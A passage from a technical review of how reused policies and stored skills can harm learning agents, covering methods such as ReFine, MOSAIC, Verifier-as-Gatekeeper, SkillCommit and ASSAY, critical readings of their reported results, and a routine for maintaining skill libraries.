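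The tests covered six simulated environments, including a hopping robot and a lunar lander, with 100 random variations of each. The variations differed so much that a source used unchanged usually did badly. With four randomly chosen sources, the method needed fewer samples than training from scratch, reusing a single source with a correction, or using A2T. It also worked well when some sources had performed poorly even in their own environments.

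The correction keeps a harmful source from limiting what the agent can eventually do, because with every θ at zero the agent is an ordinary new network. But the agent still has to learn to ignore the source, which may lead it to choose bad actions at first.

### Reducing a source's influence during training

Some methods use a source as a teacher whose influence fades. The agent chooses its own actions, but its training adds a penalty for differing from the source. Yang and colleagues multiply this penalty by

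f(t) × (1 − b)

where f(t) falls over time and b is a learned probability of dropping the source in the current state. If f(t) is 0.5 and b is 0.2, the weight is 0.4. Later, with f(t) at 0.1 and b at 0.9, it is 0.01.

When these weights were removed, so that the penalty stayed constant instead of fading, the agent learned faster than from scratch at first but ended with a worse policy because it kept imitating the source. The full method did better than learning from scratch in two navigation environments and a robot-arm task, including on navigation goals far from any earlier goal.

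The probability b rises when another source looks better, so it depends only on how the sources compare with one another. If every source is harmful, the least harmful one still looks best and the agent has little reason to drop it. In that case, protection comes mainly from f(t), which falls on a schedule whether or not the source is still useful.

Alam and colleagues compare the source with the agent's own policy instead. They set the weight to

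e^(value of the source's action − value of the agent's own action)

using the agent's current estimates of return on the target. This difference equals the difference between the two actions' advantages, where an advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. If the source's action is worth 2 more, the weight is e² ≈ 7.4. If it is worth 5 less, the weight is e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007, and the source has almost no influence.

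When the two actions are equally good, the weight is e⁰ = 1, so the source still influences the agent after its advantage has ended. Alam and colleagues reduce the potential harm by also training the source on target data. The weight is also least reliable at the start, when the agent's estimates are poor, and it depends on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 10 would raise a weight of 7.4 to about 485 million.

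The method still did well on simulated robots. When the running robot had to reverse direction, the method matched learning from scratch, which continued training did not. With the humanoid robot, it beat learning from scratch on the easier versions and matched it on the hardest. Both agents used SAC, so a difference in learning algorithm cannot explain these results, though it could explain REPAINT's. In the running-robot environment, however, a constant weight of 1 did slightly better than the adaptive weight.

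### Similarity and performance together

MOSAIC, designed by Nath and colleagues, also lets several agents share what they learn while they all train. All agents have the same frozen network, and each learns a mask that switches parts of it on or off for its own task. The masks are small, so agents can easily send them to each other.

An agent summarises 128 recent records of states, actions and rewards as a task embedding, then requests the other agents' embeddings. It requests another agent's mask only if the cosine similarity between their embeddings exceeds 0.5 and the other agent currently earns a higher return. The second condition matters because poorly trained agents often produce similar embeddings even when their tasks differ.

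The agent then blends the masks it receives with its own, and training adjusts the weights. Its own mask starts with a weight of 0.5 + 0.5r, where r is its current return on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others share the rest equally. With three masks from other agents, an agent with a return of 0.2 gives its own mask 0.60 and each of the others 0.13. At a return of 0.9, the weights are 0.95 and 0.02.

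Nath and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn on 28 navigation tasks, where the maximum total return is 28.

| Version | Highest total return | Iterations to reach 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 26.0 | 37 |
| Without the similarity condition | 20.1 | 76 |
| Without the performance condition | 25.6 | 71 |
| Without sharing | 9.6 | Never |

The similarity condition improved the final result, and the performance condition mainly improved speed. Sharing more than doubled the return even without the similarity condition. The tasks suited sharing because they formed four groups, each with one kind of task that became steadily harder, so agents that solved the easy tasks could help those on the hard ones. In another version of the method, an agent's own mask always started with a weight of one half. The average return was similar, but returns dropped sharply each time new masks arrived.

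On a second benchmark, with 14 grid-world tasks, sharing made much less difference to the final return, which was 11.67 with sharing and 10.78 without it. Sharing slightly slowed early learning but sped up later learning. Agents reached a quarter of the maximum return in 55 iterations with sharing and 46 without it, and three quarters in 119 iterations with sharing and 291 without it. The version without sharing still beat the best competing method, which scored 8.83, so most of MOSAIC's lead on this benchmark comes from its other features.

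The performance condition also has a weakness because it compares returns on two different tasks. An agent with a hard task may accept masks from agents that only have easier ones. Nath and colleagues acknowledge that raw returns may not work across environments with different rewards. The later adjustment of the weights is better evidence because it depends on how the agent performs on its own task.

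### Adding a new network to a frozen one

Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, apply a correction like MULTIPOLAR's to pretrained networks. Their method, ReFine, keeps the source network frozen and trains a small new network alongside it. A final layer combines the features from both. In the version they analyse mathematically, the prediction for input x is

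g(x) = v · f(x) + u h(x)

where f(x) is the list of source features, h(x) is the output of the new network, and v and u are learned weights. If the source features are useful, the new network only has to learn what they miss. If they are useless, it can learn the whole task from the original input. Methods that train only a layer on top of the source features cannot recover information that those features leave out.

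#### Results

Xu and colleagues compared ReFine with no transfer and with several common ways of adapting a pretrained network. They describe the no-transfer baseline in one place as reusing pretrained features and in another as a network trained from scratch. The second description fits the results better, since the baseline's accuracy hardly changed when they corrupted the source.

| Target (source) | No transfer | Other methods | ReFine |
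|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics reviews (DVD reviews) | 68.5% | 65.9–66.9% | 70.3% |
| Kitchen reviews (book reviews) | 71.7% | 66.6–71.3% | 72.7% |
| MNIST digits (USPS digits) | 62.1% | 52.2–67.0% | 70.0% |
| STL photographs (CIFAR-10) | 48.7% | 47.7–50.8% | 53.4% |
| Sketches (clip art) | 18.9% | 16.6–18.3% | 20.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.3% | 5.2–7.0% | 18.6% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (CIFAR-100) | 56.6% | 38.2–43.2% | 54.4% |

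ReFine beat the no-transfer baseline in six of the seven tests, though some of the gains are uncertain. On electronics reviews, it gained 1.8 points, but the baseline's results varied by ±2.9. In the remaining test, it lost 2.2 points and both results varied by less than 0.4, so this looks like real negative transfer, despite the paper's title. The loss was still much smaller than the other methods' losses of at least 13 points.

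Another experiment tested ReFine with sources made worse by random training labels. When 40% of the labels were random, the source was still useful, and ReFine scored 66.2%, against 56.1% without transfer. When 80% were random, ReFine and the model trained without transfer both scored 56.6%, while a linear layer trained on the source features scored 19.5%.

ReFine can also add information that the source lacked. Xu and colleagues used a model trained on gene activity to identify regions of a lymph node, a task in which each cell's position also matters. With 1,000 labelled cells, methods that relied on the model's features had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.24 to 0.29. A new network that used positions scored 0.47, and ReFine scored about 0.52. A comparable case for a robot would be adding a sensor that its old vision system wasn't trained to use.

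#### The guarantee

The theory concerns excess error, which is how far the expected squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. Let n be the number of target examples, k the number of inputs, s the smoothness of the function to be learned, p the number of source features, and ρ a measure of how much the source features miss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that the new network has a suitable size, the excess error is at most

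ρ^(2k/(2s + k)) × n^(−2s/(2s + k)) + p/n

With five inputs and a smoothness of 2.5, this simplifies to ρ/√n + p/n. The matching rate for learning from scratch is 1/√n. Suppose there are 10 source features:

| Target examples | From scratch | ReFine, useless source (ρ = 1) | ReFine, good source (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

These figures illustrate the rates and do not predict actual errors. With 10,000 examples, a useless source adds very little to the bound and a good one reduces it greatly. With 100, the error added by fitting weights to the source features is as large as the error from training from scratch. Protection is therefore weakest when target data are scarce, which is also when people most want to reuse a source. The benefit in the last column also requires a new network whose size suits ρ. The engineer doesn't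 know ρ in advance and would have to test several sizes.

Xu and colleagues derive their guarantee against negative transfer from this bound. ReFine's worst average error over a class of possible target functions is no larger than the worst for learning from scratch or for a linear layer on the source features, again up to constants and logarithms. ReFine can therefore still do worse than learning from scratch on a particular target, as it did on CIFAR-10. An appendix covers single targets, but only as the amount of data grows without limit.

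The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution. An agent's data depend on its own actions, so the guarantee does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning. There is some evidence that ReFine's design may not carry over either. In Ahn and colleagues' wall task, features from an earlier task were enough to make a new network fail. Their setup was similar but not identical to ReFine, which nobody seems to have tested on an agent of this kind.

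### What "no worse than scratch" guarantees

Li and Zhang prove that their agent eventually learns the best policy for the target, as ordinary Q-learning does. The theorem doesn't limit how long this takes, so a source could double the training time without contradicting it.

Their other theorem shows that regret, the total return lost by not always choosing the best source, grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so the average loss per trial approaches zero. But regret is measured against the best source in the library, which may be worse than learning from scratch. Logarithmic growth also concentrates the loss in the early trials. If regret grew exactly this way, half of the loss over 10,000 trials would occur in the first 100, because ln 100 is half of ln 10,000.

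For the hospital robot with the slippery atrium, a trip using the old policy has an average return of −14.4, compared with 4 for the long way. Testing the old policy on ten trips would therefore lower the total return by 184. If another source then improved each trip's return by 1, the robot would need 184 more trips to make up the loss. This is acceptable for a robot that will work for years but not for one on a short assignment.

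A good long-run average doesn't help if one trial destroys the agent. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent tries every action in every state repeatedly, which is impossible if one of those actions makes a robot fall down the stairs and break. Even a 1% chance of destroying the robot in each trial adds up to a 63% chance over 100 trials, which is what testing five sources 20 times each requires.

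An average over cases can also hide harm to some of them. On kitchen reviews, ReFine raised overall accuracy by 1.1 points, but accuracy on the class it handled worst was 65.5%, compared with 68.6% without transfer. That difference is well within the variation between runs, but the guarantee would allow a real drop of this size.

An operator can limit early losses by testing sources in a simulator first and setting a loss budget for each one on the real system. The agent stops using a source once its total shortfall in returns against the no-skill baseline reaches the budget. This limits the damage from each source to its budget plus the loss from one more trial. If a single trial could cause a larger loss than the operator can accept, the agent has to decide whether to use the source before trying it on the real system.

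## Writing skills and keeping a library in order

An agent that is still training can learn to ignore a harmful source. This correction doesn't happen automatically with written skills, so preventing harm depends on how people or programs write the skills, which ones they add to the library, and when they remove them.

### One skill per task or one per subtask

*Break It Down, Pass It On*, by Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, compares skills written from whole tasks with skills written from parts of tasks. The experiments covered 11 models on 417 AppWorld tasks, 300 office tasks (OfficeBench) and 92 data-science tasks (KramaBench). One agent worked through each task in a single run and then wrote one skill. Another split each task into subtasks, such as logging in to an app, and wrote one skill after each subtask. Both followed the same instructions for writing skills. The skills were either text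 notes or Python functions.

| Skills written from | No skills | Text skills | Code skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% (−1.2) | 18.0% (−4.1) |
| Subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% (+1.9) | 25.3% (+0.5) |

These average effects are small, but they were similar when Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of the models with the tasks in a different order. For those models, whole-task text skills lowered success by 1.3 points in the first run and 1.6 in the second, while subtask text skills raised it by 3.8 and 3.6 points.

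The two agents also worked differently, so the researchers gave the subtask skills to the whole-task agent. With two models, that agent did 9.9 points better on average than with its own skills, which suggests that the skills themselves made the difference. Compared with using no skills, it scored 12.4 points higher on AppWorld but roughly the same on the other two benchmarks.

A whole-task skill combines steps that may never occur together again. For example, a skill for buying a hard drive and messaging a friend about it includes steps for placing an order, which many tasks need, but an agent that retrieves the skill gets the messaging steps too. Combining steps can do even more harm when the skill is written as code. GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on AppWorld fell from 27.3% to 1.0% with whole-task code, because the model often called a stored function once and stopped. It ended 69% of the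 tasks within two steps, compared with 0.2% without skills. Without this model, the average loss from whole-task code would be about 2.5 points instead of 4.1.

Text is therefore a safer default than code, but code sometimes works better. On AppWorld, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 68.3% without skills to 72.4% with subtask text skills and 77.5% with subtask code skills. A model's success rate without skills did not predict which format would help it more, so an operator has to test both.

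Working in subtasks used 1.2 to 2.2 times as many tokens per task. Neither agent checked whether it had succeeded before writing a skill, and 75% to 83% of the skills came from failed tasks. Whole-task skills might do better if the agent wrote them only from tasks it had completed successfully, but the study did not test this.

### A utility score based on descriptions

Feng and colleagues propose that a useful skill should closely match some real task but also be relevant to many others. They measure the two properties separately and multiply them. Let cⱼ be the cosine similarity between the skill and task j, and N the number of tasks. Then

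specificity = P( maxⱼ cⱼ ≥ cos(tᵢ, tₖ) )

where tᵢ and tₖ are two tasks picked at random. This is the probability that the skill is at least as close to its nearest task as two random tasks are to each other. The other property is

abstractness = e^H / N, where H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ and pⱼ = e^(cⱼ/0.1) / Σᵢ e^(cᵢ/0.1)

Each pⱼ is the share of the skill's relevance that belongs to task j, and H is the entropy of these shares. The value of e^H is N if the skill is equally relevant to all N tasks, and close to 1 if nearly all of its relevance is to one task.

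Here is an invented example with four tasks, whose six pairwise similarities are 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70.

| Skill | Similarity to the four tasks | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order a hard drive for Grant" | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| "Place an order on Amazon" | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| "Check your work" | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

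The first skill is too narrow and the last too vague, so the second has the highest utility.

The utility score's correlations with success (0.98 for the whole-task agent and 0.95 for the subtask agent) are across groups of tasks. Between the lowest and highest groups, success rose from 14.0% to 24.5% for the whole-task agent and from 22.8% to 31.0% for the subtask agent. Part of this rise may come from differences between the benchmarks. AppWorld had the lowest success rates and the lowest average utility, about 0.25, while KramaBench had the highest success rates and an average utility of 0.32 to 0.36. If the groups mixed tasks from all three benchmarks, as they seem to, utility would correlate with success across groups even if the two were unrelated within each benchmark.

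A better test split each library at its median utility and reran the same tasks with only one half available. The results below are for the whole-task agent, averaged over two models and both formats. The last column averages the same models' no-skill results in the main experiment.

| Benchmark | Skills written from | High-utility half | Low-utility half | No skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Whole tasks | 15.4% | 10.2% | 17.4% |
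| AppWorld | Subtasks | 30.5% | 29.6% | 17.4% |
| OfficeBench | Whole tasks | 30.3% | 26.0% | 37.7% |
| OfficeBench | Subtasks | 34.0% | 31.5% | 37.7% |
| KramaBench | Whole tasks | 38.3% | 36.9% | 42.3% |
| KramaBench | Subtasks | 46.7% | 45.8% | 42.3% |

The high-utility half did better in all six comparisons. If the score were useless and the comparisons independent, this would happen one time in 64. But the comparisons share models and tasks, and in five of them the 95% confidence intervals overlap. In four of the six, agents did worse even with the high-utility half than with no skills. The score therefore seems to identify the better skills in a library, but a high score doesn't mean an agent should use the skill.

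The score also can't detect bad advice, because it uses only a skill's description. Two skills with the same description and opposite instructions would get the same score. It is probably most useful for finding descriptions that are too narrow or too vague before running any tests.

### Testing skills before the agent can use them

Adding every new skill to the library can eventually make an agent worse. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent over five rounds of 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. In each round, the agent attempted the tasks with all its earlier skills in the prompt, then wrote new skills. Its success rate rose from 48% in the first round to 62% in the third, when it had 105 skills, and fell to 50% in the fifth, when it had 179.

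Shang and colleagues describe harm at three levels. One skill can lower success by itself. Two skills that are harmless alone can conflict, as when one tells the agent to delete temporary files immediately and the other tells it to reuse them. Finally, the library can grow so large that adding skills no longer helps, which Shang and colleagues attribute to the first two kinds of harm.

They also argue that the damage is hard to reverse. The agent writes new skills with the old ones in its context, so it can copy a mistake from one skill into others. In one case, a faulty skill about conflicts in git, a version-control program, led to two more about merging and rebasing. After the researchers removed the original, the agent still failed four of seven git tasks. Removing eight harmful skills from the final library recovered only 1.7 points of the 12.3-point decline. Also removing all the skills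 derived from them recovered 6.7 points in total.

This doesn't show that the damage is irreversible. Anyone who had saved the third-round library could restore it, though they would lose the later skills. The small recoveries are also hard to distinguish from chance, since one task out of 50 is worth 2 points. The decline that remained after the full clean-up may have come from the large number of skills in the prompt rather than from inherited mistakes.

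#### Cold, warm and hot skills

Their remedy, Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, keeps every new skill in a cold tier, where the agent can't see it. A skill moves to the warm tier if it passes three checks:

- It has all the required fields in the right format.
- Adding it to the current library doesn't lower the agent's success on 14 tasks reserved for testing skills.
- A language model finds no invented facts, contradictions with existing skills or unsafe advice in it.

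Only hot skills go into the agent's prompt. To choose them, the system starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the warm skill that most improves success on the 14 tasks, stopping when no remaining skill improves the result. This can exclude a skill that passed on its own but conflicts with one already in the set.

| Round | Success, every skill admitted | Skills | Success, with the gate | Skills |
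|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The 72% overstates how well the method works on new tasks, because the agent wrote its skills from these same 50 tasks. On 25 tasks kept separate, it scored 44% with the final gated library and 32% with three general handwritten skills, a difference of three tasks. Shang and colleagues do not report how the ungated library did on those 25. On a different benchmark of 200 tasks that each require a single shell command, the agent scored 57.5% with the handwritten skills, 65.5% with the ungated library and 69.0% with the gated one. Skills admitted without any checks still helped on these short tasks. The agent solved only seven more tasks with the gated library than with the ungated one, though the gated library had about a fifth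 as many skills.

Shang and colleagues argue that such different trends could not arise by chance across 50 tasks. But they report only one five-round sequence for each method, and each round builds on the last, so a few early skills that happened to be good or bad could affect all the later results.

The gate is also unreliable with only 14 tasks. In the noisiest case, where the agent has a 50% chance of solving each task, a skill that lowers success by 5 points would pass more than a third of the time, even with three attempts per task in each condition. Using the same 14 tasks in every round also favours skills that happen to suit them. The gate still seems worthwhile, since removing it lowered final success from 72% to 62%, the largest drop from removing any one part. Removing the joint selection lowered it to 64%, the language model's review to 68%, and the format check to 70%.

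Testing uses more tokens than Shang and colleagues suggest. They count only the language model's review as a model call, but the agent that attempts the 14 tasks is also a language model. Three attempts at each task, at about 0.8 million tokens per attempt, use 34 million tokens for each candidate skill. In the final round, the smaller library saved 0.25 million tokens per attempt, so it takes about 135 later attempts to save as many tokens as testing one skill uses. Testing is worthwhile for an agent that runs constantly, but not for one with a few tasks a week, unless errors have serious consequences.

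### Extending a skill to new cases

The gate controls which skills enter the library, but a sound skill can still do harm if it is rewritten to cover too many cases. *SkillCommit* (He and Yang, 2026) starts with a correction for a single case and broadens it only when tests support the change.

When the agent fails a case, a teacher model sees the right answer and writes a short correction that must not contain it. The agent retries the case with the correction, and if it fails again, the teacher revises the correction, for up to three attempts. The agent succeeded on 88.0% of the failed cases this way, but some of those successes may be luck. If an agent solves a case half the time anyway, it has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, even if the corrections are useless. Retrying each case without the correction would show how often this happens.

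The system next looks for existing skills with similar text. It tests each one on the new case and tests the new correction on the cases that the existing skill covers. The compatibility score is the share of these tests that succeed. For example, if an existing skill covers three cases and solves the new one, and the correction solves two of the three old ones, the score is (1 + 2)/4 = 0.75. If the score is high enough and a language model classifies the skill and the correction as fixing the same kind of mistake, the system writes a broader skill to replace the old one.

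A broader skill replaces the old one only after the agent has solved every old and new case with it. If the agent solves only some of them, the system can save a narrower skill for those cases and keep the old one. For example, one skill about legal exemptions grew from two cases to five over four versions. Three attempts to add a sixth case failed, so the five-case version stayed.

He and Yang tested SkillCommit on six reasoning tasks, including airline rules, basketball contracts, legal exemptions and ciphers. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised the average score from 68.2% to 87.8%, compared with 73.7% for the best of six other methods. Three of the six averaged below the no-skill baseline with that model, and four did with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On 100 airline cases, SkillCommit and an older method called ExpeL each corrected 24 failures, but ExpeL also caused the agent to fail eight cases it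 had previously solved, while SkillCommit caused no new failures.

Much of the improvement came from the tests. The agent solved 13 of 45 basketball cases without skills and 32 with the full method. It solved 19 when the system merged corrections without checking that they were compatible, and 22 when the system skipped the final check of broader skills. He and Yang found that some similarly worded corrections gave conflicting instructions, and that merging them removed conditions the agent needed.

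The method requires cases with known answers, and He and Yang don't report how much the results vary between runs. The method also tests a skill only on the cases it is supposed to cover, so it can miss harm to other tasks. Verifier-as-Gatekeeper checks for harm on a general set of tasks but doesn't check whether a skill works everywhere its description claims, so a library needs both kinds of test.

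### Why large libraries lower performance

Even if every skill in a library is useful for some task, the agent still has to find the right one. *More Skills, Worse Agents?* (Song and Wei, 2026) defines skill shadowing as what happens when other skills in a library lead an agent to use the wrong skill or none at all. The paper distinguishes this from context overhead, the harm caused by the longer list of skill descriptions in the prompt.

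The experiment covered only the 38 combinations of SkillsBench task and model (Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6) where each of the task's own skills raised success by at least 4 points. The agent attempted each task with only those skills available, then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. It saw the description of every available skill and chose which ones to open.

To separate the two effects, Song and Wei sort runs by whether the agent opened only helpful skills, opened at least one other skill, or opened none. Context overhead is the change in success within the first and last groups, weighted by how common those groups were with the small library. Shadowing is the rest of the decline, which comes from runs moving between groups. An invented example shows the calculation:

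| Skills opened | Share of runs, small library | Success | Share of runs, large library | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful ones | 90% | 60% | 60% | 55% |
| None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| At least one other | 0% | – | 10% | 10% |

Overall success falls 16 points, from 56% to 40%. Context overhead accounts for 0.9 × (60 − 55) + 0.1 × (20 − 20) = 4.5 of those points, and shadowing accounts for the other 11.5.

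The measured results were as follows, with all effects in percentage points.

| Library size | Total drop | Context overhead | Shadowing | Opened only helpful skills | Opened none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful skills only | – | – | – | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| 52 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 80.3% | 16.1% |
| 102 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 64.4% | 28.3% |
| 202 | 21 | 7 | 14 | 52.6% | 38.5% |

Song and Wei conclude that shadowing is the main cause of the decline. It accounts for about two-thirds of the drop with 202 skills, and the 95% confidence interval for its effect, 6 to 26 points, excludes zero. But the interval for context overhead is −13 to +25 points, which is too wide to show that this effect is small.

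The two models failed in different ways. With 202 skills, Haiku opened no skill in 65.9% of runs, up from 19.1%, and opened a wrong one in 4.8%. Sonnet kept using skills but opened a wrong one in 14.0% of runs. For Sonnet, the estimate for context overhead (11 points) was larger than the one for shadowing (4 points), though neither was distinguishable from zero. The wrong-choice rates work out to 44 runs across both models with 202 skills, but the paper's list of frequent mix-ups adds up to 109, so wrong choices may be more common than the rates show.

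The benefit Haiku loses when it stops opening skills isn't necessarily negative transfer, because the baseline here is having only the right skills. An agent that ignores its skills may need a clearer instruction to use them, while one that opens the wrong skill needs better descriptions or a shorter list. In a task about counting coins in a Super Mario video, for example, the agent repeatedly opened a general skill for extracting video frames instead of the skills for that task. Noting in the general skill's description that it doesn't count objects might have prevented this.

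### How a library can gain while one skill does harm

A skill library can improve results overall even if one of its skills is harmful, because the other skills make up for it. Whether a skill is harmful can also depend on which other skills are present. *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents* therefore treats a skill's reliability as a joint property of the skill, the rest of the library and the type of task. It builds on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members.

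Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks with every combination of three skills:

| Skills available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A | 60 |
| B | 56 |
| C | 52 |
| A and B | 68 |
| A and C | 54 |
| B and C | 58 |
| A, B and C | 62 |

Adding skill C to A and B reduces the number of tasks the agent solves from 68 to 62, even though C adds 2 successes by itself and the full library adds 12.

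To calculate C's Shapley value, we add the skills in every possible order and average the change that C makes:

| Order | Change when C is added |
|---|---|
| C, A, B | 52 − 50 = +2 |
| C, B, A | 52 − 50 = +2 |
| A, C, B | 54 − 60 = −6 |
| B, C, A | 58 − 56 = +2 |
| A, B, C | 62 − 68 = −6 |
| B, A, C | 62 − 68 = −6 |

The average for C is −12/6 = −2. The same calculation gives +7 for A and +7 for B, and the three values add up to the library's total gain of 12. The table also shows that C does harm only when A is present, so the problem is a conflict between A and C.

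The 6 tasks gained by removing C are a better guide to whether to delete it from this library than the Shapley value, which includes combinations of skills that the agent won't use. But comparing the library with and without one skill can also mislead. If two skills are duplicates, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless even though deleting both would lose their whole benefit. An operator should therefore delete one skill at a time and test again after each deletion.

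Exact Shapley values require testing every combination of skills, which quickly becomes impractical. Ten skills have 1,024 combinations, and the 37 skills in the final gated library of Shang and colleagues have about 137 billion. Sampling random orders reduces the work, but each result still has sampling error. The method is most practical for a few skills that the operator suspects of conflicting. *SkillShapley* (2026) applies it inside a single skill, treating each block of instructions as a member of the group. It reuses results for combinations already run and cuts or revises instructions based on their values.

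### A maintenance routine

The following routine combines the methods with the strongest evidence and adds some checks that they leave out.

Each skill should cover one subtask and preferably come from a successful attempt. Its name should describe the general procedure, such as "Place an order on Amazon" instead of "Order Toshiba hard drive for Grant", and it should note unexpected behaviour, such as a shopping cart that lists its contents under "cart_items" instead of "products", as Feng and colleagues instructed their agents. Huang, Xu and colleagues found that it also helps to explain why agents fail and to forbid specific harmful actions. Each skill should state when to use it and when not to, as SkillCommit's skills do. The file should also record the skill's source task, the model that wrote it, and the other skills in context at the time, so that someone can later trace a copied mistake.

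New skills should stay out of the agent's prompt until they pass a test. Operators should run the source case several times with and without the skill, then run tasks from the same field that the agent already solves, to see whether the skill breaks any. Safety checks belong at this stage too. Reliably detecting a 3-point loss takes at least 1,000 tasks, so few operators can test every skill thoroughly. Testing a batch of, say, 16 skills together against the current library takes fewer runs. If performance falls, the operator can split the batch in half and test each half. If one skill is responsible and the results are clear, four rounds of splitting will find it. If both halves look fine separately, two skills probably conflict. Operators should save a copy of the library before admitting each batch, and regularly replace some of the test tasks so that skills don't become tailored to them.

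Developers should review the library after every change of model, tools or type of work, and whenever it has grown substantially. Each review should include runs with no skills and runs with the last saved version of the library. How often an agent retrieves a skill is not enough to judge whether it helps. Feng and colleagues found that agents retrieved code skills about as often as text skills, or more often, even though the code skills helped less. Withholding a skill at random from a small share of ordinary tasks gives better evidence, but only about large effects. For example, withholding it from 200 of 2,000 suitable tasks would reliably detect an effect of about 10 percentage points.

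| What the review finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The skill doesn't help even on its source task | Retire it |
| The skill helps alone but the library does better without it | Look for a conflict, then rewrite or remove one of the skills involved |
| The agent opens the skill for the wrong tasks | Narrow the description and add exclusions |
| The agent never opens the skill | Put it in the context by hand, and improve the description only if the skill helps |
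| The skill helped the old model but not the new one | Hide it from the new model |
| The whole library does worse than its last saved version | Restore that version and readmit the newer skills in batches |

Maintainers should retire a skill by moving it out of the agent's reach rather than deleting it, because it may become useful again if the model or tools change. Before retiring a skill for bad advice, they should check the skills that the agent wrote while that skill was in context, and retest any that repeat the advice. If a skill harms only some tasks, it may be worth splitting it, or hiding it for those tasks, instead of retiring it.

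## Deciding whether to load a stored skill

Even a well-kept library contains skills that help on some tasks and do harm on others, so the agent has to choose which to load each time. Retrieval first finds skills that may be relevant, and a gate then checks whether each one applies to the current situation.

*Skill or Skip?* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the agent found the right skill but should have skipped it. A user wanted to buy 100 shares at a limit of $150 each. Without skills, the agent placed the order correctly. With a skill for placing stock orders, it looked up the current price of $227.16, tried to buy at that price, and failed because the account balance was too low. The skill closely matched the request and even included an instruction to keep any price the user had set.

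Chen and colleagues also compared 513 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair were on the same task, one with access to skills and one without. Access helped in 13.5% of the pairs, did harm in 8.4% and made no clear difference in the rest. The average cosine similarity between task and skill was 0.721 where skills helped and 0.719 where they did harm, so a similarity threshold would hardly have separated the two groups. The effect also depended on the model. On 124 function-calling tasks, skills helped Qwen3-14B 21 times and harmed it 6 times, but helped Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 5 times and harmed it 16 times.

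### Masking skills at random

ASSAY, the masking method from the coffee-grinder example, judges applicability from measured results on similar tasks. Wang and colleagues start with 15 development tasks and draw 12 random subsets of the library, giving each skill a 40% chance of inclusion in each subset. The agent attempts every task with every subset, which takes 180 runs. Each skill then gets a score for each task:

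score = success rate in runs with the skill − success rate in runs without it

Suppose 5 of the 12 subsets contain a skill, and the agent solves a task with 2 of those 5 subsets and with 5 of the other 7. The score is 2/5 − 5/7 = −0.31, so the skill seems to do harm on this task.

ASSAY next repairs the library. If a skill's highest and lowest scores are at least 0.40 apart, a language model can split it into two versions with different conditions. For example, one rule was to go through every page of results, which helps when the agent is comparing products but wastes steps when it is buying a known item. The model wrote a separate version for each situation. ASSAY keeps a split only if the agent does at least as well as before on the development tasks. It processes up to 15 skills this way, then retires skills with negligible effects and merges near-duplicates.

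The paper's stated rule retires any skill with an average score between −0.10 and +0.10. That would have retired 100 of the 103 skills in GPT-5.1's library, but the agent still had about a hundred skills at test time, so the rule actually used must have been narrower.

Finally, ASSAY tailors the library to each new task. It averages each skill's scores on the eight most similar development tasks, with weights proportional to e^(5 × cosine similarity), so a task with a similarity of 0.7 counts 2.7 times as much as one with 0.5. ASSAY hides skills whose average is below −0.10, but it loads the whole library if fewer than 30 skills would remain.

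#### Results on AppWorld and τ-bench

Wang and colleagues tested ASSAY on AppWorld's harder set of 417 tasks and on 115 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The earlier methods in the table are ACE for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two others for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. ACE collects lessons from past attempts.

| Model | AppWorld, alone | AppWorld, earlier method | AppWorld, ASSAY | τ-bench, alone | τ-bench, ASSAY |
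|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 52.5% | 49.9% | 66.4% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.0% | 63.1% | 69.3% | 63.9% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.4% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.2% | 38.9% | 41.0% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.1% | – | 85.4% | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.3% | – | 75.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4% | – | 54.9% | 65.2% | 73.9% |

All seven models improved on AppWorld, and GPT-5.1 gained 13.9 points. However, at least one of GPT-5.1's figures must be wrong, because an overall success rate can't be lower than the rate at every difficulty level. The paper gives its success rate with ASSAY as 66.4% overall, and as 88.9%, 68.7% and 71.3% on the three levels.

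Two models gained nothing on τ-bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models were already too competent to benefit, but GPT-5.4 started with a higher score than either and gained 7.0 points. The researchers did not test an unmasked library on τ-bench, so those results don't show what masking contributed.

#### How noisy the scores are

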